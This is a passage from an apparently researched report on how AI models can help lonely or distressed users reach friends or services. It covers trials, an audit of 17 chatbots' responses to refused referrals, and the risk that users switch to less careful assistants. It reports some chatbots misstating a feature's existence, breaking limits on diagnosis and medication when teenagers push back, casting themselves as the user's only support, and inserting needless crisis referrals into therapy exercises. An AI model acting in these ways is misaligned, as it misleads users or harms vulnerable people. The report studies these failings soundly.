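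*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the app on 486 undergraduates at three American colleges in autumn 2024. Half got the app for six weeks and were told to use it at least twice a week, while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups, as one might expect while students settle into a term, but it fell faster among those with the app, whose sense of belonging also rose. Both effects were very small, with standardized coefficients of −0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. Depression, anxiety and stress did not detectably change.

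Cachia and colleagues suspect that the social gains came partly from acting in the real world. The trial can't confirm this, because students on the waiting list had neither the activities nor a friendly chatbot, and they knew they were missing something. When students with the app described using it, 22% credited the chatbot with some benefit and 8% credited the activities. The statistical evidence is also fragile, since most of the positive results only just passed the usual threshold and the researchers tested more than a dozen outcomes. Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The trial is encouraging mainly because an app that kept pointing students towards other people left them no lonelier, and perhaps slightly less lonely.

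### What the assistant can do tonight

General assistants are good at the small tasks between deciding to contact someone and sending the message. They can write and role-play a conversation, and many can search the web. None of the trials above tested these tasks separately, so the rest of this section is a judgement based on the obstacles people report.

Dana's first step is to text Ruth. The assistant could suggest, "Hi Ruth, sorry I vanished. Not up to talking about it yet but I'd like to see you. Coffee Saturday?" The question at the end is easy for Ruth to answer. Dana should change whatever doesn't sound like her. A polished paragraph about valuing their friendship would be worse, because Ruth might wonder who wrote it.

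The reply may be harder to deal with than the first message. If Ruth writes back within a minute, "Oh no, what happened??", Dana faces the conversation she was avoiding and may go quiet for another three weeks. It helps to have a second message ready, such as "We broke up. I'll tell you on Saturday." An assistant that helps only with the opening could leave her worse off, with one more unanswered message and a worried friend.

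It is better to rehearse a phone call than to draft it. Many people who have decided to see a doctor hesitate to call because the receptionist will ask what the appointment is about. The assistant can play the receptionist while the user tries out an answer, which might be as short as "I'm not sleeping and I'd rather explain to the doctor." Research reviewed by Bora and colleagues offers some support for this. A programme for 107 college athletes, which included role play and a personal plan for seeking help, raised the odds of seeking it about fivefold. The programme also included education and videos, so role play may account for only part of the effect. Rehearsal can also become a way of putting off the call, so after a round or two the assistant might ask what time the surgery opens.

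When someone needs a service, the assistant can do the searching. It should name a clinic that takes new patients and say when it is open and what it charges someone on the user's income. This is far more useful than "There may be a low-cost clinic near you", which leaves most of the work to a tired person. The assistant should look these details up each time, because they change, and tell the user what it couldn't confirm. A wrong phone number does more harm here than in most searches, since someone who has finally worked up the courage to call may not try again. The assistant should also consider how the user can make contact. About one in seven of the reluctant Koko users said they had no phone, and a text or web chat service would suit them better than any hotline.

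A written summary can help with a doctor's appointment, which may last only ten minutes. If Dana were still sleeping badly in another month, hers might read:

> I've been sleeping about four hours a night for seven weeks, since a breakup. I wake at 3 and can't get back to sleep. I'm still working but making mistakes. Cutting out coffee after lunch hasn't helped. I want to know what else I can try and whether this could be depression.

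In the summary, the assistant should include only what Dana has told it and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. Dana should read the summary before anyone else does and take out whatever she likes, such as the mention of the sofa, which her doctor doesn't need. A written summary might also help people who feel their thoughts are too intense to say aloud, because they can hand it over instead.

It also helps to decide when to act. Peter Gollwitzer named plans of the form "when X happens, I will do Y" implementation intentions. In 2006 he and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved the achievement of goals by about 0.65 standard deviations. Most of those goals didn't involve asking for support, and texting a neglected friend may be harder than taking a vitamin pill, but making a plan takes little effort. At half past midnight, deciding "I'll send it when I sit down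 on the train tomorrow" is better than rushing a message and regretting it soon after.

Some assistants can now act for the user by filling in a clinic's form or sending a message from the user's account. This comes closest to a warm handoff, and it could greatly help someone too exhausted to deal with a website. The user should see exactly what will be sent, and to whom, and approve it each time. An assistant that texted Ruth without asking would take the decision away from Dana, even if Ruth were delighted. Ruth would also first learn of the breakup from that text, and Dana would have no say in how she was told.

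This help can create a new dependence. If the assistant writes every text to Ruth, Dana will be in touch with her friend but no better at writing to her, and Ruth will be partly talking to a machine. The assistant should help most with the first message, which is the hardest, and less with later ones. Once Ruth has replied, Dana may well not need any help.

### Choosing someone in advance

Since May 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users name a Trusted Contact, whom ChatGPT alerts directly if it detects a serious safety risk. The feature is optional and works only for users who have set it up beforehand.

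Users can consent to an alert before a crisis, when they are calm enough to consider whether a sister, say, is the right person to name and whether being contacted would frighten her. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that in focus groups, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts wanted to choose someone while they were thinking clearly (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). An alert that a person has arranged in advance is much easier to defend against the charge of paternalism than one that a company decides to send. The friend still takes on a lot, and ought to know what they may one day receive and have the chance to refuse.

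Few people will set up the feature if they don't know it exists. The NPR reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who opened a new account in September wasn't told about it either. When Chatterjee asked ChatGPT about the feature, it suggested that she might be thinking of a different app. After she insisted, it confirmed that the feature existed and said that users have to turn it on in the settings. OpenAI said that adoption was good but gave no figures. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature when someone typing shows signs of suicidal thoughts and significant distress, and that the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations.

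A crisis is a poor moment to introduce the feature. Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they would be harder to follow if she were very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Even then, some of those at greatest risk may decline. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and she doubted that a bot could talk them out of it.

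Trusted Contact wouldn't help Dana, because it is meant for serious danger and she isn't in any. Designers shouldn't extend it to cover her, because an alert telling Ruth that her friend seems lonely would mortify Dana, and she would probably stop confiding in the assistant. But letting her choose someone in advance would still work if the assistant contacted nobody. On a better evening, it could ask whether there is someone she would like to be reminded of if she goes quiet again. If she names Ruth, the assistant would later be mentioning Ruth at Dana's request.

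## Responding when the person says no

Suppose instead that the assistant asks Dana whether she would like to think about how to answer Ruth, and she writes, "No. I don't want to talk to Ruth or anyone else. I'd rather just talk to you." Designers should expect this answer. People in distress are often less willing to seek help than people who feel fine, so an assistant prepared only for "yes" will often have no suitable response.

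### Why people in distress refuse help

Psychologists call this tendency help negation. Wilson and Deane (2010), in *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, use the term both for refusing or avoiding available help and for the survey finding that people with worse symptoms report weaker intentions to seek help. In their survey of 302 Australian university students, those with more suicidal thoughts were less inclined to turn to friends, family or professionals, and more inclined to turn to no one. This was true even of suicidal thoughts below the clinical range.

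Dana has no suicidal thoughts, so research on depression is closer to her case. In *Intentions and barriers to help-seeking in adolescents and young adults*, Baldofski, Scheider and colleagues (2024) asked 9,509 young people at German schools how likely they would be to seek help for a mental health problem. On a seven-point scale, willingness to turn to friends, family and other informal sources averaged 4.62 among those without depressive symptoms, 3.91 among those with milder symptoms and 3.33 among those with symptoms in the clinical range, nearly a standard deviation below the first group. Willingness to see a professional was low in all three groups and varied much less (2.56, 2.28 and 2.33). The most depressed group was thus the least willing to turn to friends and family, the kind of people an assistant would suggest to Dana.

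The most depressed respondents were also more likely to have sought help in the past. 61.0% had done so at some point, compared with 21.2% of those without symptoms, so some of them were turning down something they had already tried. Among respondents who ruled out professional help and explained why in their own words, 10.8% of the most depressed group mentioned a bad experience of therapy, as did 5.2% of those without symptoms. Only one of the 111 people in the most depressed group who wrote an answer preferred to talk to family or friends, compared with 51 of the 194 without symptoms.

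These surveys can't show that distress makes people refuse help. A hostile family, for example, could make a teenager both depressed and unwilling to confide in them. The unwillingness may also sometimes come first. *Exploring the association between help-seeking intentions and suicidal ideation*, an analysis of 7,828 Australian men, found that those more willing to turn to friends and family were less likely to develop suicidal thoughts. The pattern may not hold for every kind of distress. *Suicide literacy, suicide stigma, and help-seeking attitudes among men* linked symptoms of depression among male students in Ireland to more negative attitudes to seeking help, but anxiety symptoms to more positive ones.

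In *Can Hopelessness and Adolescents' Beliefs and Attitudes About Seeking Help*, Wilson, Deane and Ciarrochi found that beliefs and attitudes about professional help explained why 269 Australian high school students were reluctant to see professionals. Hopelessness did not explain the students' help negation. This is mildly encouraging, because an assistant can ask about a belief and sometimes correct it.

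A refusal is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't need other people or that they are getting worse. Many people who feel fine also prefer to manage alone. Among the German respondents who ruled out professional help, self-reliance was a stronger reason for those without symptoms than for the most depressed.

### What 17 chatbots did after a refusal

The most direct evidence on how assistants respond to a refusal comes from an audit that Nepal and colleagues published in October 2026. They ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, for a total of 2,550. In each conversation, a simulated user first disclosed suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user then changed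 the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history. The audit counted any recommendation to contact or be near another person as a referral, so a chatbot that switched from suggesting a hotline to suggesting a friend still counted as persisting.

In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot's first reply contained a referral, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific service. The chatbots differed widely after the first refusal. Out of ten refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 still recommended outside help after an average of 0.01, and Gemini 3.7 Flash after an average of 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the referral after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations, while 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

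The table shows six of the chatbots. Referral figures are percentages of conversations, and the others are percentages of replies given while the user was refusing.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Offered to keep talking | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
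| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 94.6 | 97.0 | 1.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 0.8 | 34.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0 | 96.7 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but rarely offered to keep talking or asked whether the user was safe. GPT-5.6 Luna also persisted, but it almost always did both. It kept asking about safety after the user changed the subject, including in 90.7% of its replies to the messages about medieval history. That persistence may be right for someone who has just said they plan to kill themselves, but it would be too much for someone who is only lonely.

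The audit's measure of persistence ends at the first reply without a referral, so it can't distinguish a chatbot that pauses its referrals from one that stops making them. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral almost at once, but it asked about safety in every reply and suggested outside help again in 76.0% of conversations after the subject changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped early, and it returned to the referral in only 1.3% of conversations.

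Only 2.0% of the replies that urged the user to get help included a question about what stood in the way. Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 had the highest rate, but it included such a question in only 12.2% of its replies to refusals.

Chatbots that stopped referring users elsewhere sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation was −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 listed crisis lines for a user who had mentioned wanting to die. When the user turned them down, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," although it also asked about the user's safety.

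This was the audit's least reliable measure. A language model coded the replies, and it agreed with a human rater on 84% of a sample. On another set of 200 replies, it classified 35.0% as presenting the chatbot as the user's support, while three other language models gave figures between 14.5% and 28.0%. Models from the same company also tend to behave alike, and all four Claude models were among the least persistent, so the 17 chatbots are not independent cases. The relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

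In all five cases where the researchers tested two consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less. OpenAI's models changed the most, with average persistence falling by about half. GPT-5.6 Sol was still referring the person after ten refusals in 54.7% of conversations, compared with 26.0% for GPT-6 Sol. Nepal and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a new version is safer in long conversations, but they can't say why persistence fell. Nobody knows how much persistence is best, so it is also unclear whether the fall is bad.

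The audit is only a rough guide to Dana's case. Its closest match is the 850 conversations that opened with a passive wish to be dead, and even these are more serious than anything she has written. In them, the chatbots kept repeating the referral through an average of 3.01 refusals, and they returned to it after the change of subject in 40.0% of conversations. When the user had disclosed an intention to act, they persisted through an average of 4.27 refusals and returned to the referral in 68.4% of conversations. Persistence varied much more between chatbots than with the seriousness of the disclosure.

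The simulated user also never explained a refusal, softened or changed their mind. A chatbot that asked about obstacles got another scripted line in reply, so the audit can't show whether asking works. The researchers tested the models without system prompts (the hidden instructions companies add to their apps), so they may respond differently in the apps people use.

### The dispute over persistence

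Nepal and colleagues think that dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify when someone is suicidal. They suggest that chatbots could borrow from gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople to notice distress, ask about it and connect the person to help. One well-known gatekeeper course for suicide prevention, Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), is named after the steps it teaches.

Help negation is a strong argument for persuasion. If the people in most trouble are the most likely to refuse help, an assistant that treats every refusal as final will give up soonest on those who most need someone. In gatekeeper training, the aim is to connect the person to help without becoming their main source of it. Much of the persuasion taught there consists of finding out what stands in the way and helping to solve it, rather than repeating the suggestion. Gemini 3.7 Flash was persistent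 but did badly by this standard, because it repeated the referral without dealing with the reason for the refusal.

The argument for gatekeeper training is stronger than the evidence that it changes behaviour. In a 2008 trial led by Peter Wyman in 32 American schools, a gatekeeper training called QPR made staff much more confident. But the increase in asking students about suicide was largest among staff who already talked to students about distress.

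Mental Health First Aid, a course for the public, is also gatekeeper training in the broad sense, but its advice on depression favours accepting a refusal. Mental Health First Aid International's *MHFA Depression Guidelines* (2019) recommend asking why the person doesn't want professional help. If they still don't want it, the helper should tell them they can get in touch if they change their mind. The helper must respect the refusal unless someone is at risk of harm, and must never use deception, coercion or threats. The guidelines warn that pressure "could turn them off seeking help altogether".

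This argument may be even stronger for an assistant than for a friend. Mental Health First Aid Australia's *Someone I'm concerned about doesn't want my help* suggests that a helper who pressed too hard should apologise and show that they are still willing to help. A friend will usually get the chance to do this, but an assistant may not, because a user who feels nagged can close the app and never come back. If Dana did that, she would lose the only place where she has told the full story, and she would be no closer to Ruth. She also has a right to refuse, whether or not her reasons are good.

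However, the guidelines rest on expert opinion. In *Offering mental health first aid to a person with depression* (Bond, Cottrill and colleagues, 2019), a panel of 36 people with personal experience of depression, mostly their own, and a panel of 17 professionals rated 352 possible pieces of advice. The guidelines include only advice that at least 80% of each panel rated important or essential. These ratings don't test whether pressure puts people off, and 45% of the panellists already taught Mental Health First Aid.

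The panels also disagreed about what to do after a refusal. The people with personal experience wanted helpers to offer to check in later, but too few professionals agreed for the guidelines to include this advice. The panel with personal experience also rejected advice to ask whether anyone else knows how the person feels, which is a mild warning for an assistant that relies on this question. But the votes are a poor guide to exact wording, because the final guidelines recommend an almost identical question, whether the person has spoken to anyone else about it.

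Critics of safety training object to badly placed referrals even when the user hasn't refused anything. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 simulated moments from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients deliberately relive a memory to process it. A panel of three other language models judged the replies. The paper reports 274 flagged cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services during the exercise. When a patient recalled a past sexual assault, for example, Qwen 3.5 treated it as happening now and urged the patient to contact emergency services.

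The strongest version of this criticism is that an unneeded hotline number does harm, because it interrupts what the person is doing and shows them that the listener has misunderstood. If Dana said no to talking with Ruth and the assistant replied with the 988 hotline number, she might conclude that it saw her breakup as an emergency and be more guarded the next night.

The study is weak evidence for harm, because it involved no patients and had no clinicians judge the replies. The judging models also differed on which replies were therapeutically appropriate, with one giving an average score of 0.90 out of 1 and another 0.52. Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not compare the same model with and without it.

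The study also used exercises in challenging unhelpful thoughts. The researchers added phrases such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to 29 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost never inserted crisis resources into the trauma exercises, now often ended by checking on the client's safety. The researchers counted this as interference, but many clinicians would want such a check if a client said that. Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had inserted crisis resources most often in the trauma exercises, added no safety content here. How often a model misplaces referrals therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

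In Dana's case, these positions conflict less than they seem to. QPR is designed for people who may be suicidal, and Mental Health First Aid makes an exception to respecting refusals when someone is at risk. Both favour asking about obstacles, and neither gives a reason to recite a list of services again. They still differ on whether to raise the subject again later. If Dana's assistant waits, she will probably have a few more lonely evenings, but if it presses her, she may stop talking to it. Waiting therefore seems better, but this is a judgement, and Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has tested which response to a refusal best supports help-seeking.

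### A sequence for non-acute conversations

After a refusal in a non-acute conversation, an assistant can take four steps:

1. Accept the no.
2. Ask once what stands in the way, unless the person has already explained.
3. Keep helping, without claiming to be enough.
4. Return to the subject only if something changes.

When Dana says she doesn't want to talk to Ruth or anyone else, the assistant could reply, "Okay, we'll leave Ruth. Is it still the explaining, or something else? You don't have to say." It also shouldn't go on to suggest her sister, then a therapist, then a helpline. She said "anyone else", so working through a list of other people would still be pressing her. This step is based on expert opinion, as no trial has compared accepting a refusal with pressing on.

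The question makes sense even though Dana has already mentioned the explaining, because she still said no when the assistant offered a way around it. Suppose she answers, "Ruth never liked him. She'll be really nice about it and that's worse." This is a new obstacle, and a short text that avoids explaining wouldn't remove it. Assuring her that Ruth won't be smug would start the kind of argument that motivational interviewing tries to avoid. The assistant could instead write, "Being comforted by someone who saw it coming does sound hard. Do you want to talk about his messages, or work on getting some sleep?"

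Asking about obstacles is the best tested of the four steps, but the trials on Koko and the Dutch helpline's website concerned crisis services and had mixed results. Nobody has tested the question on someone who doesn't want to text a friend. The assistant should ask only once, because repeatedly asking Dana for a reason would make her defend her refusal.

Suppose Dana then writes, "You're the only one I can talk to anyway." A good reply would be, "We can talk as long as you like tonight. I only know what you type, though, and I can't come round with dinner." Dana has raised the subject herself, so the assistant can mention its limits once without asking her to do anything about them. If it said it would always be there for her, it would be accepting the role of her main support. If it said it was only an AI and she should contact a professional, it would be breaking its promise to drop the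 subject.

This step is untested. The audit suggests that chatbots tend to present themselves as the user's support when they stop referring the user elsewhere, but it didn't measure whether this harms anyone. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged its limits in 1.3% of its replies to refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 90.2%. Mentioning these limits sometimes, when the user raises the subject, would therefore be a change for both.

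The assistant also needs to remember the refusal, or it may ask about Ruth again the next night. A short note that Dana can see and delete, saying she doesn't want to discuss contacting people, would be enough. It would also be less intrusive than a record of how sad she has been.

A change could be something Dana says about herself, such as that she has missed two days of work. Another bad night like the others wouldn't count. The assistant should be open about why it is returning to the subject: "I know you didn't want to talk to anyone. Missing work is new, though, and I think you should see your doctor about the sleep." If she writes that she wishes she could fall asleep and not wake up, the assistant should abandon the sequence, ask directly whether she is thinking about suicide, and tell her about crisis support, whatever she has refused before.

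A change could also make contact easier. Suppose Dana mentions four days later that Ruth has put a card through her door saying there's no need to reply. The assistant could ask, "Does that make her any easier to face?" Raising the subject again after a change is as untested as the previous step, but here the assistant is responding to something Dana brought up. If she says no, the assistant can ask what she would like to talk about instead.

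## Whether users leave for less careful assistants

If Dana feels pressed to answer Ruth, she can open a different assistant within a minute. One objection to suggestions of any kind is therefore that they drive people to assistants with weaker safeguards. If Dana ended up with an app that encouraged her to forget her friends, it would have been better for the first assistant never to have asked about Ruth. But she might also stay with the same assistant and stop telling it how she is, or stop looking for support altogether. A company can see when a user leaves, but it can't easily tell a user who is hiding her distress from one who has recovered.

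None of the research described here measured how many people do any of this because an assistant suggested contacting someone. The direct evidence comes from a few interviews and studies of online forums, and most of it concerns refusals, bans or the loss of a favourite model.

### Switching to another assistant

The clearest case is one of the six users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed about refusals. She was discussing ritual uses of a prayer with ChatGPT when it said it couldn't break curses for her. After refusals like this she "opted for Gemini", which couldn't go as deep as she wanted but could at least guide her somehow. She left because ChatGPT wouldn't discuss her religion, and that is very different from being asked about a friend. It also isn't clear that she moved to a less careful assistant, since a later Gemini model was the most persistent chatbot in the audit by Nepal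 and colleagues.

People who use AI for romance provide better evidence that some users look for weaker safeguards. *Technically Love* (2026) analysed 3,292 Reddit posts about romantic or sexual relationships with AI, written between 2017 and August 2025. Users who complained about tighter restrictions often asked for or recommended other platforms, mostly because these allowed more erotic content and had looser moderation. Several people left a platform but kept using AI companions. However, they had lost something they came for, whereas Dana would lose nothing if her assistant asked about Ruth. About 91% of the users in the study posted only once, so it can't show how many moved.

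Users can also get a less careful answer without switching assistants. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers aged 13 to 17. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, more than 80% of the chatbots broke their limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often, with failure rates rising by 10 to 12 percentage points. These figures are for chatbots without a system prompt about teenage users. An assistant that keeps users by giving in to them may therefore be no safer than the one they would have switched to.

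### The protests over GPT-4o

Many more people had a reason to leave when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth. The company removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests and retired it in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users described GPT-4o's successors as "cold" and "robotic", though its title suggests that the newer models were not less empathetic.

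*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify. Only 2.32% were mainly about alternatives or moving to them, while 7.91% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model behaved. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28.18% argued that nothing else was an adequate replacement.

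The 2.32% does not measure the share of users who left. The hashtag attracted people who wanted to stay, and anyone who had happily settled on another assistant had little reason to keep posting. The posts also came from just 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each. The study does show that the most vocal users spent far more effort on getting the old model back than on discussing which assistant to switch to.

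*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 posts about OpenAI's removal of a ChatGPT model, taken from nine days in August 2025. It uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (staying to complain). One user wondered whether it was time to get used to Gemini, and another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" taking away a child's plate. Lai argues that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. If so, a suggestion that Dana can easily decline should provoke much less anger than the removal of a model. However, the posts came from 381 accounts, which can't represent ChatGPT's users.

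User complaints can lead a company to weaken safeguards even if nobody leaves. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at reducing unhealthy emotional reliance, as Wu notes, but it brought GPT-4o back within days after users complained. A company that fears losing users may likewise drop suggestions to seek human contact, which would make the assistant less careful for everyone.

### When Character.AI shut teenagers out

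Character.AI went much further than changing its chatbots' tone. After several lawsuits from parents, it stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters from 25 November 2025, according to the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*. Some teenagers were relieved. One wrote on Reddit, "I'm so mad about the ban but also so happy," and hoped that an addiction might finally be over, Dataconomy reported. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users of companion apps supported limits on sexual content for minors but objected to losing the comfort and creative play as well.

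Nobody knows how many of these teenagers moved to other apps. Some probably never left. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that the company enforced its age limits weakly and that a false age was enough to get in, though its evidence that young people still had access is anecdotal. A teenager who gives a false age is less protected than before, because the service now treats them as an adult.

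Figures on the app's overall use wouldn't show whether safeguards drive users away either. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes users furious about guardrails, but also about advertisements, usage limits and a smaller choice of models. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy protection to find a buyer, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The app is still running, but it will close if no suitable buyer appears, and its users will then have to leave whatever they think of its safeguards.

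### Staying but hiding distress

Therapists face this problem too. One professional told Tang and colleagues that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels betrayed and thinks, "Now, I'm not going to tell you anything." She can hope to repair the relationship over time, but she doubted that an AI could. Her clients were reacting to something far more drastic than a suggestion, as some feared she would call the police again. But the man ChatGPT sent to a doctor also worried about his privacy, even though nobody had threatened to call anyone.

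Dana could learn to hide things without deciding to. If the assistant advised her to see a doctor every time she mentioned sleeping badly, she might stop mentioning it and talk only about the sofa. The assistant would have no reason to raise the subject again, and its makers might count her as a success. If she later began to think about suicide, she would already be used to leaving things out. In this respect hiding can be worse than switching, because a user who switches may still tell the new assistant everything.

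The best protection is probably to make it easier for users to refuse openly than to lie. If Dana can say "I don't want to talk about Ruth" and the assistant remembers it, she has less reason to pretend that she and Ruth have made up.

### Giving up on support

Another man Tang and colleagues interviewed came to accept that ChatGPT was "just a machine trying to be safe", but still felt that nobody could help him. In Ajmani and colleagues' study, repeated helpline information made one person's distress worse. Another participant grew calm enough while talking to an AI to call their regular therapist in the morning. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that a templated helpline referral could discourage a teenager who is opening up for the first time from seeking support again. This is plausible, since a first attempt may shape what someone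 expects from the next, but the paper does not measure this effect.

All of these cases involve refusals or crisis referrals, so they are weak evidence that a question about Ruth would make Dana give up.

### What happened after bans elsewhere

Researchers have measured user migration much better in other parts of the internet. These cases are only analogies, because they concern pornography and extreme political forums and all involve bans or blocks.

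Since 2023, about half of US states have required pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google search data to estimate the effects three months after the laws passed. Searches for the main site that complied fell by 51%. Searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%.

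These percentages can't show what share of users moved to sites that ignored the law, because each has a different starting point and they measure searches rather than visits. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing data from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50 hours, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites that ignored the law and 10 stopped. About a fifth of the affected time therefore went to less compliant sites, and there was no meaningful move to obscure ones. The data cover only adults and exclude private browsing.

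In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them: The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. After the moves, daily posts fell by 55% in The_Donald and 73% in Incels, and The_Donald lost about 65% of its daily active users.

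Those who moved had been unusually committed. Members of The_Donald whom the researchers could trace to the new site had written an average of 127 posts on Reddit in the four months before the restrictions, compared with 37 for all its users. The researchers traced people by username, which may exaggerate the difference, since someone who keeps a username is probably more attached to the community. On average, these people posted less after moving. The share of toxic posts about the group's favourite targets rose in The_Donald but did not change significantly among the Incels.

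A ban forces everyone who still wants the service to get round it, go elsewhere or do without. A suggestion leaves the service open, and Dana can ignore it by typing about something else. Switching would take more effort, because she would have to explain the last three weeks to a new assistant, and explaining is what she has been avoiding with her friends. Far fewer users should therefore leave after a suggestion than after a ban. The difference shrinks if the assistant repeats the suggestion every night or won't help until she has called someone, because she can then no longer really have the conversation she came for.

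### How many departures would outweigh the benefit

A simple calculation shows how many departures a designer could accept, though all its figures are invented. Suppose an assistant makes suggestions to 10,000 users. As a result, an extra 3%, or 300 people, contact someone, and each gains one unit of benefit. Each user who leaves because of the suggestions loses half a unit. The gains and losses are equal when

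300 × 1 = departures × 0.5

which gives 600 departures, or 6% of users. The policy does net good as long as fewer than 6% leave because of it.

The answer depends heavily on what a departure costs:

| Average loss per departure, compared with the gain from one contact | Departures at which the policy stops doing net good |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 6% |
| The same | 3% |
| Twice as much | 1.5% |
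| Five times as much | 0.6% |

The average loss could easily be high if the most vulnerable users are the ones who leave. Suppose a third of those who leave are in serious trouble and lose five units each, while the rest lose half a unit. The average loss is then two units, and the limit falls from 6% to 1.5%. The Reddit bans give some reason to worry about this, since the most committed members followed their communities, and the heaviest users of an assistant tend to be lonelier. Help negation could lower the limit further by reducing the average gain. If the people who act on suggestions are mostly those who were already coping, and each gains only half a unit, the limit falls to 0.75%.

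The calculation should also include users who stay but become guarded. Suppose, with the original figures, that another 5% of users do this and each loses a fifth of a unit. Their losses cancel 100 of the 300 units gained, so the limit drops to 4%.

The limit is higher if users lose less by leaving. Someone who stops using the assistant because she has started seeing her friends again has lost nothing. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. If half of those who leave lose nothing and the rest lose half a unit, the limit doubles to 12%.

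The 3% figure matters most, because if suggestions lead nobody to make contact, any user harmed by leaving makes the policy a net loss. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives some hope for suggestions about friends but little for suggestions of professional help, so a designer can't assume the benefit.

### Whether common standards would help

If every major assistant handled these conversations similarly, users would have less reason to switch, and a careful company would worry less about losing customers to a careless one. Some people support shared rules, mostly to protect children, but they disagree about who should write them. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could produce a confusing patchwork, and favours industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented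 harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a legal duty of care instead of voluntary commitments.

Standards wouldn't reach every service. Sites that ignored the age laws already accounted for half of the time people spent on top adult sites, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run an open AI model at home. But there was no meaningful shift to obscure adult sites, which suggests that a standard would cover most people if the largest assistants followed it.

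A more serious objection is that common standards could spread bad defaults. Tang and colleagues warn that regulation may encourage standardized replies that are easy to defend in court but ignore the user's situation. They cite California's SB 243, whose required crisis referrals resemble the generic ones that some of their participants found dismissive or unsafe. Current practice would be a poor model for a standard, since chatbots are quick to name a service but seldom ask what keeps the user from contacting it. If regulators required all assistants to recite the same list, users who might have switched would have no better assistant to switch to, and more of them might hide their distress or give up.

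A common standard for non-acute conversations should therefore be narrow. It could require assistants to keep helping after they suggest human contact, respect a refusal and never invent a phone number, while leaving companies free to try different wording and timing. Dana could then change assistants without losing those protections, and a company that found a better way to ask about Ruth could use it.

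## Testing whether the suggestions work

A company that thinks it has found a better way to ask about Ruth can't confirm it by reading the assistant's replies. A good reply benefits Dana only if she decides to write to Ruth, Ruth answers, and their conversation does Dana some good. Before release, designers can test little more than the reply itself, usually with a benchmark, a set of test conversations with scoring rules.

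OpenAI's 97% compliance score on emotional reliance measures the model's responses, not whether its suggestions led anyone to contact a friend. A high score can make it easy to overlook what happens after the response.

### What goes into the benchmarks

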